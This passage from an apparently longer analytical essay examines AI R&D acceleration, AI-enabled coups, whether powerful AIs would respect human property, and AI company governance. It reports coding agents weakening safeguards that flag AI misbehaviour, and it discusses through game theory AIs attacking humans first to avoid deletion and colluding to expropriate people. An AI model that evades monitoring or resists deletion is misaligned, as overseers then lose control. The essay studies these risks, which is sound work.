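The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and its staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They estimated that, on an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it.

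Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimate's weaknesses. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, the tasks have clear right answers, and the models are close to the maximum score on many of them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI is probably speeding up the research, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence that it has doubled the pace.

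Progress was already fast during the comparison period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. So progress can also speed up without AI doing the research.

Much of AI's progress comes from better software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the computing power needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 on a basic test fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. If such gains continue, AI could keep improving even during a shortage of new chips.

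### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of the growth, and compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

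Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's rough guess for today to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Cotra writes that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

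The extrapolation fails if each improvement in AI makes the next one harder to find by more than it helps the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning acceleration with no extra staff or chips, as

a + bc > 1.

A 1% improvement in existing software directly raises the rate of new improvements by a%, where a is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. It also makes AI c% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability raises that rate by b%, so the total effect is a + bc percent. If a is 0.5 and b and c are both 0.7, the total is 0.99, and progress with fixed staff and chips would gradually slow. If b and c are both 0.8 instead, the total is 1.14 and progress accelerates.

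They estimate that the real feedback loop is still too weak. Each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by 15%, but the increase has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by about 2.4 rather than the required 4. However, the 9% is a rough estimate based on engineers' reports, and it has been rising. The calculation also predates METR's assessment.

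*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds the question almost evenly balanced. In its model, AI research speeds up indefinitely only if AI improves quickly enough in two ways. It has to take over more kinds of research task, or the tasks that still need people will limit overall progress. It also has to do more work per chip, or each task it takes over will get a shrinking share of the same chips.

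For each condition, he estimates how many times the relevant quantity doubles when total research effort doubles, and both numbers must exceed 1. His estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for work per chip (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. They held together in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that progress differ tenfold.

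The 49% chance of self-sustaining acceleration is not the chance of a sudden transition, because the model doesn't estimate dates and acceleration could begin slowly. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

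Suppose superintelligence is five years of progress, at the 2024–25 pace, beyond the first AI that can do all of its own research. Nobody knows the real distance. Suppose also the nearest rival is six months behind.

| Pace, compared with 2024–25 | Time the leader needs to reach superintelligence | How far behind the rival is, in years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 5 years | 0.5 |
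| Twice as fast | 2.5 years | 1 |
| Ten times as fast | 6 months | 5 |

At ten times the pace, the leader reaches superintelligence just as its rival gets its first fully automated researcher. So a fast transition can put one competitor far ahead of the others even if its lead in months doesn't grow. Rivals might catch up by copying or stealing the leader's methods, or the leader might use its AI researchers to extend the lead.

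### What could slow it down

AI researchers need chips to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their main model the two are good substitutes, so adding many AI systems as researchers could accelerate progress on its own. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of important experiments, the two can barely substitute for each other, so extra researchers would add little without more chips.

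METR's finding counts somewhat against the second model, since AI labour seems to have sped up progress without faster growth in training compute. The finding isn't conclusive, because researchers may first use up the ideas that take little compute to test. Tadepalli's model leaves out this bottleneck and any shortage of training compute, so his 49% may be too high. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several bottlenecks.

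Factories and electricity supply are slower to expand. A new chip plant usually takes years to build, and connecting to the grid can also take years. Cunningham and colleagues point out that electricity, capital or the size of the economy could limit the growth of computing power. They also warn that AI might improve quickly at narrow skills such as optimising software without improving as much at the broader work the economy pays for.

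These limits affect the four ways of losing a claim differently. Real interest rates can jump as soon as investors expect rapid growth, even if the power stations needed for it are years away. But a controller that wants to ignore courts and armies needs robots, weapons or control of other people's computers, and perhaps factories too. Investors could therefore reprice claims well before anyone was strong enough to void them.

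People could also choose to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each laboratory pause when its models reach agreed performance limits, until it can understand and monitor them well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's curve for one of the proposed measures, although he sees drawbacks in that measure. After a security incident in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

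A narrow restriction may delay progress only slightly, though. When OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra models in August, the computing power going to one kind of Astra research fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A pause by the leader alone would also let its rivals catch up. That would help holders of financial claims if the main danger is a single winner, but hurt them if a less scrupulous company took the lead.

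### How far apart the developers are

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be moving at similar speeds. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The companies measure different things, so a difference of a few months means little, but neither looks years ahead of the other.

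METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. This difference could mean that Anthropic is increasing its lead, but METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Anthropic says it redacted information that could accelerate other developers, which suggests that it believes it knows things they don't.

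Outsiders also can't see the best models. Mowshowitz notes that, judging only by public models, one could argue that progress has not accelerated apart from a single jump, but that this is hard to defend once internal models are included. A government that based its rules on released products would be acting on old information.

The same problem affects open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. These have tended to trail the best released models by months, and must trail the unreleased ones by longer. Having the weights also isn't enough to compete, because running millions of AI workers takes a lot of chips. Peter Wildeford, also quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their own AI as ordinary users do. So open weights may prevent a monopoly on knowledge but still leave power with whoever owns the data centres.

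Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that the concentration of power depends on what drives the acceleration. If better software is enough, one company or country could drive it alone, and power would by default end up there. If AI also has to design better chips and build more factories, the explosion would involve many countries and industries, each of which could withhold something the leader needed. The need for chips and factories would therefore both slow the transition and spread power more widely.

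### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for widespread human cooperation in seizing power. Anyone overthrowing a government has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse to help. If AI can do their jobs, the plotter needs far fewer people.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. The leader of a country or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally, so that no official is left to refuse an illegal order. Someone at an AI developer could give its models a secret loyalty that survives after other institutions, including armies, have adopted them. Or a small group could have exclusive use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or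 weapons design.

Of these routes, exclusive access depends most on a fast transition, because a short lead gives a bigger advantage when progress is quick. The others could work slowly. An army might automate over ten years and still end up with soldiers that answer to one person. The usual proposals for preventing such concentrated control are to train AI to refuse orders that would help create it, let outsiders test models for hidden loyalties, and give several parts of government access to the best systems.

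Alexander doubts that a chief executive could quietly alter every model. This objection is strongest for secret loyalties, because many colleagues could notice the change, but it weakens as AI takes over those colleagues' work. OpenAI reported in October that two of its own coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. The incident shows that the monitoring a whistleblower would rely on can fail, although it was not a power grab.

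### Why a fast transition need not void old claims

If five companies in three countries reached superintelligence within weeks of each other, a saver's 30-year bond might lose most of its market price, and one of the winners might bankrupt the company whose shares she holds. But her government would immediately need chips, power stations and weapons to keep up with its rivals. It would probably want to borrow to buy them, which would give it a reason to keep paying its existing debts, since lenders would be wary of a government that had just defaulted. Companies would still need suppliers who trusted their contracts. The courts that enforce debts and contracts could therefore well survive, unless the rivals went to war or agreed to divide everything among themselves.

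Now suppose the transition takes fifteen years and one company gradually acquires nearly all the world's computing power. The saver receives thirty payments of $30 without disruption, but the government comes to depend on the company for its defence and most of its tax revenue. By the end, the company could decide whether the Treasury makes the thirty-first payment. The extra years would have helped the saver only if a competition authority, a legislature or the company's own shareholders had used them to stop the company from gaining this power.

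The argument that a fast transition would void existing financial claims therefore depends on speed leaving one actor far ahead of the rest. Aschenbrenner's date of 2028 could be right even if no actor gains such a lead. If progress runs at roughly double the old pace, as METR estimates, a six-month lead equals about a year of progress at the old pace, which is probably too little for a company to overpower a state. At ten times the old pace, the same lead equals five years, which might be enough.

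## Whether powerful AI systems would have reason to respect human property

If nobody gains an overwhelming lead, many powerful AI systems could exist at once, and some might pursue their own goals. These systems would have to deal with each other as well as with people. Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that people could live safely among such systems without sharing their values. He compared it to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need neighbours who obey laws that protect property. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people's retirement income would buy a comfortable life in a vast and rich economy.

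Hanson later defended this view against the philosopher David Chalmers, who worried that humans might not survive alongside AI that was neutral about their existence. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson says it would be easier to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to stay loyal than to prove that AI systems will always have benign values. A commenter objected that property is only a convention. That is true, but a convention can be very hard to abandon when everybody relies on it.

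### Why AIs might want human titles to stay secure

Guive Assadi thinks AIs would rely on this convention too. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AIs that work, trade and invest want to keep what they earn.
2. No AI is strong enough to guard its property against all the others, so each relies on a general expectation that owners keep what they own.
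3. If AIs seized human property, each of them would have reason to fear that its own came next. Many would invest less, or demand more pay for their work.
4. Each AI therefore has something to lose if human titles fail, even when taking them would be easy.

This argument doesn't require AIs to like people or to want anything people make. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says people could be "pure rentiers", living off land and shares while AIs did all the work.

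Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. He says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation did not cause all of the decline. Peasants planted less when they expected to lose the harvest, but people who live on dividends do no comparable work that they could cut back.

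Filan argues that AIs could agree to take property only from owners who do nothing useful, which would leave every working AI safe. Assadi answers that the best AI of one year will eventually be obsolete and will want to keep its savings when that happens, so a rule that idle owners lose their property would threaten it as well as people. Even AIs that never expected to become obsolete might worry that weaker AIs would stop working for them under such a rule.

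This is a good answer as long as AI keeps improving and old AIs remain separate owners. It is much weaker if AIs expect upgrades that keep them useful. Assadi suggests that people might get upgrades too. But Filan points out that engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains didn't evolve to be.

### How trade could make peace more profitable than war

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein rely on a different motive. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that AIs would leave people alone because trade with them is worth more than what an attack would bring. Today an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has good reason to delete it, and the law lets her. An AI with its own goals therefore has reason to attack first. People who expect this have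 reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with these payoffs, in which the AIs' payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, even though they would each get 3,000 under peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

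Threats of punishment wouldn't deter an AI that already expects deletion, because it has nothing more to lose. A peace treaty wouldn't prevent an attack either, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the treaty. A right not to be deleted might work, but only for certain payoffs. Suppose a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans who wanted to keep exploiting AIs would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience better for the AIs than fighting, which would leave the humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone.

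Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then sell someone a vaccine formula in exchange for some computing power, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. Each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but they can go on indefinitely, while an attack ends them. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, more than a successful surprise attack would have brought.

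That count leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general just mean that more exchanges were necessary, but this is true only up to a point. If an AI values each exchange at a fraction d of the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3/(1 − d),

which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With an exchange every day, this allows an AI to value next year's gains at about 80% of today's and still prefer peace. With one exchange a year, even slight impatience would make it attack. And an AI whose goals changed with every task would have no reason to care about next year's trade at all. Assadi would accordingly give property rights only to AIs with fairly consistent goals, and he doesn't think it makes sense to give them to models like Claude 4.5 Opus.

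Even a patient AI might attack if it expects people to attack, because its payoff would be 1,000 if it fought and zero if it waited. Peace is the better choice only when both sides expect it. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs would help create that expectation, because people who enforced an AI's contracts would show that they intended to keep trading.

In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Whether this would carry over to AIs depends on why it happened. An AI could respond to a financial stake in the same way, but if trading shares changed how the Israelis felt about their neighbours, there may be no equivalent in an AI.

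### Where cooperation breaks down

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives a simple test for when theft benefits the thief. At first glance, it does when the value of the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of anything its owner would produce with it. A simple game-theoretic model can also include what the thief might lose.

Suppose an AI gains 10 a year by trading with a human owner. It could instead seize her property, which is worth 100 to it, but this would cost 30 and end the trade, leaving a net gain of 70. The AI values each year's gains 5% less than the previous year's, so 10 a year forever is worth 10/0.05, or 200, and trading is the better choice. If the AI has no rights, suppose there is also a 30% chance each year that its owner deletes it or confiscates what it has earned. Trade is then worth only about 30, which is less than the AI would gain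 by seizing the property.

Now suppose people become weaker. The AI gains only 2 a year from trade, and seizing the property costs it only 5. If it owns property worth 1,000 itself, what it does next depends on how other AIs would react:

| Situation | Value of trading | Value of seizing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI and the owner meet only once | 10 | 70 |
| They meet every year, and the AI has rights | 200 | 70 |
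| They meet every year, and the AI has no rights | 30 | 70 |
| The AI has rights, but people have become weaker | 40 | 95 |
| People are weaker, and seizing creates a 10% risk that the AI loses its own property | 40 | −5 |
| People are weaker, and that risk is only 1% | 40 | 85 |

Trade protects a human owner while she has something to offer. Once she has little to offer and can hardly resist, her protection comes mainly from the AI's interest in keeping its own property secure. Assadi's argument therefore matters most when people's labour is worth little, a condition that superintelligence would probably create.

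Salib and Goldstein think those conditions could take a long time to arrive. People don't run on chips, so an AI that was short of chips might pay them to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, and save its computing power for more valuable work. But an AI that was short of energy would be competing with people for something they need to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to take over power production and let people starve. The shortage of chips might not last, since robots could build more chip factories.

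People could also lose property gradually as they became weaker, without any war. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would expect to get 40% by fighting, so it would accept any peaceful division that gave it more. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 95%, they would expect 76% from a war, so people could keep at most 24% in a peaceful settlement. If better weapons also reduced the destruction to 1%, people could keep at most 6%.

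Assadi accepts that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational. His example is Thomas Jefferson's plan to pressure Native Americans into exchanging most of their land for ploughs and training in modern farming. He denies that taking everything is usually rational. He says that when Andrew Jackson's government broke its agreements with the Cherokees and removed them from their land, other tribes had good reason to fight instead of negotiating.

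In one respect, people become safer as they become poorer compared with AIs, because AIs have less to gain by taking their property. If people owned 10% of all wealth, AIs that seized it and shared it among themselves would each become about 11% richer. If the seizure cost them nothing, that gain would justify up to a 10% risk of losing everything. If people owned only 1%, the gain would justify only a 1% risk. Rich AIs might well decide that so small a gain was not worth frightening one another.

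### Whether AIs could make an exception for people

Whether AIs would respect human property therefore depends largely on whether they would see taking it as a threat to themselves. Assadi considers three rules that could replace general property rights. These would limit property rights to a single superintelligence, to AIs that are exceptionally good at coordinating, or to all AIs.

He concedes that his argument fails for a single AI that outgrows everyone else within days, because it wouldn't need anyone's trust. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5% to 10%, much lower than the roughly even odds of self-sustaining acceleration in Tadepalli's model. However, such acceleration could leave several AIs in competition.

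A group of AIs might act as one if its members could trust each other completely. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds or jointly build another AI to represent them. Assadi doubts that either would work perfectly. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so an AI could not prove what it was going to do by showing another its internal workings. One of the AIs building a shared representative could also hide a back door in it.

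He is probably right that AIs would still have trouble trusting each other, but they may not need much trust to exclude people. They only need a simple rule that every AI can understand and check, such as "humans don't count". People follow a similar rule with animals, which is why the farmer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example can take a hen's eggs without alarming his neighbours.

When Filan raises the comparison with animals, Assadi replies that we don't trade with ants because they can't understand an offer, whereas people can. He thinks people could keep the kinds of property they understand even if AIs also used contracts too complicated for any human. A man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand Amazon's corporate structures, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. However, a state can punish either of them. If the AIs were the state, the seller's property would depend on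 whether they still wanted to enforce his rights.

Assadi replies more convincingly that the line between people and AIs may be hard to draw. He expects many kinds of AI to develop gradually and join organisations that also contain people, so that their property becomes mixed up. If an AI had lent money to a human homeowner, seizing the house would also take away the AI's security for the loan. If AIs and people owned shares in the same company, cancelling the human shares would make the AI shareholders richer, but they might wonder who would decide the next cancellation. This mixing would offer less protection if brokers' records and land registers showed which owners were human, since AIs could then cancel the human owners' titles and compensate any AI that lost money.

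Filan also worries that once one AI has expropriated people, the others will have less reason to hold back. If each of 100 independent AIs has only a 0.5% chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is 39%. Assadi answers that the others might stop that AI to protect the whole system. They would have to be strong enough to do this and care enough about the precedent to accept whatever they would lose by intervening.

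For AIs to have reason to respect human property, there must be many of them, close enough in strength that none can defeat the others alone. Their goals must last long enough for their savings to matter to them, and they must have no easy way to cancel human titles without also cancelling their own. Assadi estimates a 5% to 10% risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery even if AIs get property rights, and thinks the risk might be twice as high if they don't.

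### What AI property rights would cost shareholders

Assadi's proposal would itself take income from today's investors, because AIs would own their wages instead of the companies that built them. Assadi says people could still own land, data companies, chip companies and basically everything except the AIs themselves, and he compares the change to the end of slavery. A saver's shares in an AI company would remain valid but could lose most of their value.

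He suggests that companies might avoid this by training AIs to hand over their wages voluntarily. Assadi considers it an advantage of his proposal that it would give companies a stronger commercial reason to align their AIs. Filan objects that a company that could train its AIs to hand over their wages could probably train them to do whatever else people wanted, so people would hardly need property rights to protect them. Assadi answers that the first AIs may be easy to align, but later ones may drift from their makers' values, and people will need another protection by then.

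They also discuss a compromise in which the company keeps a fixed stake in the AI's earnings. With a 10% stake, shareholders would get a tenth of what full ownership would have given them from the same work, but they might still be better off if AIs with rights were much less likely to revolt.

### Losing property without a theft

AIs that respected property law could still leave people with very little, because governments can change the law. A permanent tax that took 90% of ground rent would cut the price of land by about 90%, though every owner would keep legal title. Such a tax could also be an easy way to tax human property while largely sparing AI property. If people owned most of the land and AIs owned most of the machines, a land tax would fall mainly on people, even if the law did not distinguish them from AIs. AIs that hoped to live on rent in the future might object, but others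 could support the tax without fearing for their own property.

If AIs could vote, they could pass such a tax themselves. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether AIs should have political rights. But they argue against giving AIs a right to reproduce, since an AI can copy itself as easily as a person copies a file. If every copy had a vote, AIs could outnumber human voters once they had enough computers to run on.

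People might keep their property even if they lost political control. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and non-citizens often can't vote, yet few governments impose ruinous taxes on them, because this would destroy the benefits of doing business with them. That offers some comfort to people who still produce something, but less to someone who lives on the rent from a field, since she has no work to withhold and can't take the field abroad.

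Human voters could also lose influence even if AIs never get the vote. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, competition pushes each company and state to rely on it more, and people lose influence without any AI planning to take it. The losses can reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer depend on people could spend their profits lobbying for laws that favour AI over human owners.

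*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (who blogs as L Rudolf L), supports Laine's argument about states that no longer need their citizens by comparing them to oil states. Like a ruler who lives off oil, a government that got nearly all its revenue from AI companies could ignore human landowners who complained about a tax. Norway avoided the usual problems of oil wealth, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Human owners would likewise have a better chance of keeping their property if they secured legal protections while the state still needed their work and taxes.

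Millidge and Mowshowitz argued that people's share of wealth would probably shrink even without hostile laws. Assadi also expects AIs with property rights to control most of the world's property eventually, because they would earn higher wages than people and invest the money. People could still become much richer, but they would have much less influence over tax laws than when they owned everything.

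## Whether shareholders could enforce their rights over an AI company

Most people who hope to profit from superintelligence will have to hold shares in the companies that build it, directly or through a fund. In their written statements to investors, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to put profit first.

### OpenAI's warning and its profit caps

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it announced that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that it would raise the money through a hybrid of a charity and a business. Investors' returns would be capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and the nonprofit would get anything above the cap.

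Microsoft later invested in a subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC. The subsidiary's operating agreement, the contract between the company and its investors, began with a boxed warning. It warned that investors might lose all their money, that it was wise to think of investing "in the spirit of a donation", and that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

In the contract, this statement mainly protected OpenAI against investors who might later complain that nobody had told them the risks, though people often quote it as a forecast that money will lose its use. The sentences after it probably mattered more, because they put the company's duty to its mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and left it free to reinvest whatever it earned. An investor who never received anything would have had trouble showing that OpenAI had broken a promise, whatever money was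 worth by then.

The caps were in tension with the warning, because they mattered only if money still had value and OpenAI earned an enormous amount of it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that it would not be okay for one group of investors to have that.

If OpenAI had built AGI, its caps on investors' returns would have denied them nearly all of the company's value. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions to value an OpenAI with AGI at $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have received less than 1% of this, or under $309 billion, and the nonprofit most of the rest. OpenAI reportedly planned to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. A 100-fold cap would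 then have reached about 250-fold in 2030 and 9,540-fold in 2050, according to *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Microsoft received about 27%, which would be worth more than $8 trillion in Lovely's scenario. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got 26%, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, the Foundation would have to wait until about 2040 to use that right.

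Investors gained money from the restructuring but very little control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time.

### The clause that tied Microsoft's rights to AGI

Before 2025, Microsoft's licence covered only the technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. By declaring AGI, the board could have cut off the company's biggest investor from new technology just as it became most valuable. In 2023 the two companies reportedly agreed to define AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. This made a premature declaration harder, but a real superintelligence would easily meet that definition.

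The October 2025 agreement changed the clause to require a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. It also let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models that came after AGI. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* describes this as a significant concession by the nonprofit, which lost exclusive control of AGI.

Microsoft won these terms while OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and still relied on its data centres. A small investor with the same contract would have had nothing to bargain with. The new terms also still need a court to enforce them, because a panel that verifies whether AGI exists has no power to make anyone hand over a model.

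### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors must balance that purpose against the "pecuniary interests" of shareholders and the interests of other people the company affects.

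The prospectus separates the right to profits from the right to control:

| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and others, including the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
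| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Two shares with no right to profits therefore decide who runs the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that owners of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

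Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the company to its mission. The trust's seats are for people with no financial stake in Anthropic, and its trustees choose four of the company's seven directors. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, as the blogger loops notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), and the company's charter before the share sale gave shareholders no way to override the trust. However, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

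The founders' special share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Public shareholders could then elect the minority of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then split into three groups elected in different years. Even if the trust disappeared too, shareholders would need two annual elections to replace a majority of the board, and a sudden transition could be over before the second.

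Anthropic's warnings about AI itself are unusually blunt for a company selling shares. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company tells investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a big enough disaster. Anthropic also concedes that its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

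Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz thinks the company is downplaying the danger. The warnings could still limit what a shareholder recovers, because someone who bought shares after reading that the trust might act against her financial interests can hardly sue Anthropic for hiding this.

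### Promising in advance to share a windfall

OpenAI's caps resembled the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under the clause, an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large compared with the world economy. The promise costs little when made, because such profits are unlikely, and it might win the goodwill of employees and governments.

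The clause could work like an income tax with rising bands. Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year, and a company promises nothing from profits below 0.1% of that output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above 10%. A company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing. One that earned $6 trillion would owe about $11 billion from the second band and $960 billion from the third, or 16% of its profits.

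A court could probably enforce this if the company had signed a proper contract with somebody entitled to sue, such as a foundation set up to distribute the money. But the company could reduce what it owed by moving its best models to a separate business, or by spending all its income on new data centres so that it reported little profit. A careful contract could cover both possibilities, though it could hardly stop the two sides from agreeing to change it later.

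OpenAI's experience suggests that such a change is a real danger. Its caps on investors' profits were binding, but the nonprofit that stood to gain from them gave them up for a 26% stake. Investors wanted better terms and the company wanted their money, which was enough to bring this about without superintelligence.

A Windfall Clause would reduce what shareholders received, but enforcing it would depend on much the same institutions as enforcing their rights. A court strong enough to collect $971 billion from a company with superintelligence could probably also make that company respect its shareholders' legal rights. The clause could therefore help people who own no shares while courts can still enforce the law, but it would not protect them from a company that ignores courts.

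### Voting, suing and selling

Suppose the saver bought twelve Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83, for about $1,000. A few years later, the company's superintelligent systems earn huge sums, but its shareholders receive none of the money.

She could vote for new directors. In a company with one vote per share, she would need other shareholders to vote with her, and managers who would step down when they lost. At Anthropic, she would lose even if every other public shareholder joined her, unless the founders backed her or were divided. Lichtenberg explains that if most founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Public shareholders might then win a general vote, though the trust would still choose most of the board.

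Controlling the board may not be enough either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. He was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The directors had the legal right to fire him, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff and its investors' money, so the investors won without a vote. Managers with superintelligent systems might need neither the staff nor the money, and could then refuse to leave if the board fired them.

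A shareholder's chance of winning a lawsuit depends on what the managers did with the gains. If they spent everything on data centres, she would probably lose, because courts generally leave such decisions to directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in the outcome. Anthropic's investors also have no promise of dividends, as Mowshowitz points out in his reading of the prospectus.

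If Anthropic gave its products away, a shareholder might cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends because he wanted to expand his factories and sell cheaper cars. Michigan's highest court made the company pay its shareholders about $19 million, though it let him go on expanding. But Anthropic, unlike Ford's company, has a public purpose in its charter. It is a public benefit corporation in Delaware, where the law lets directors of such companies sacrifice some profit for that purpose.

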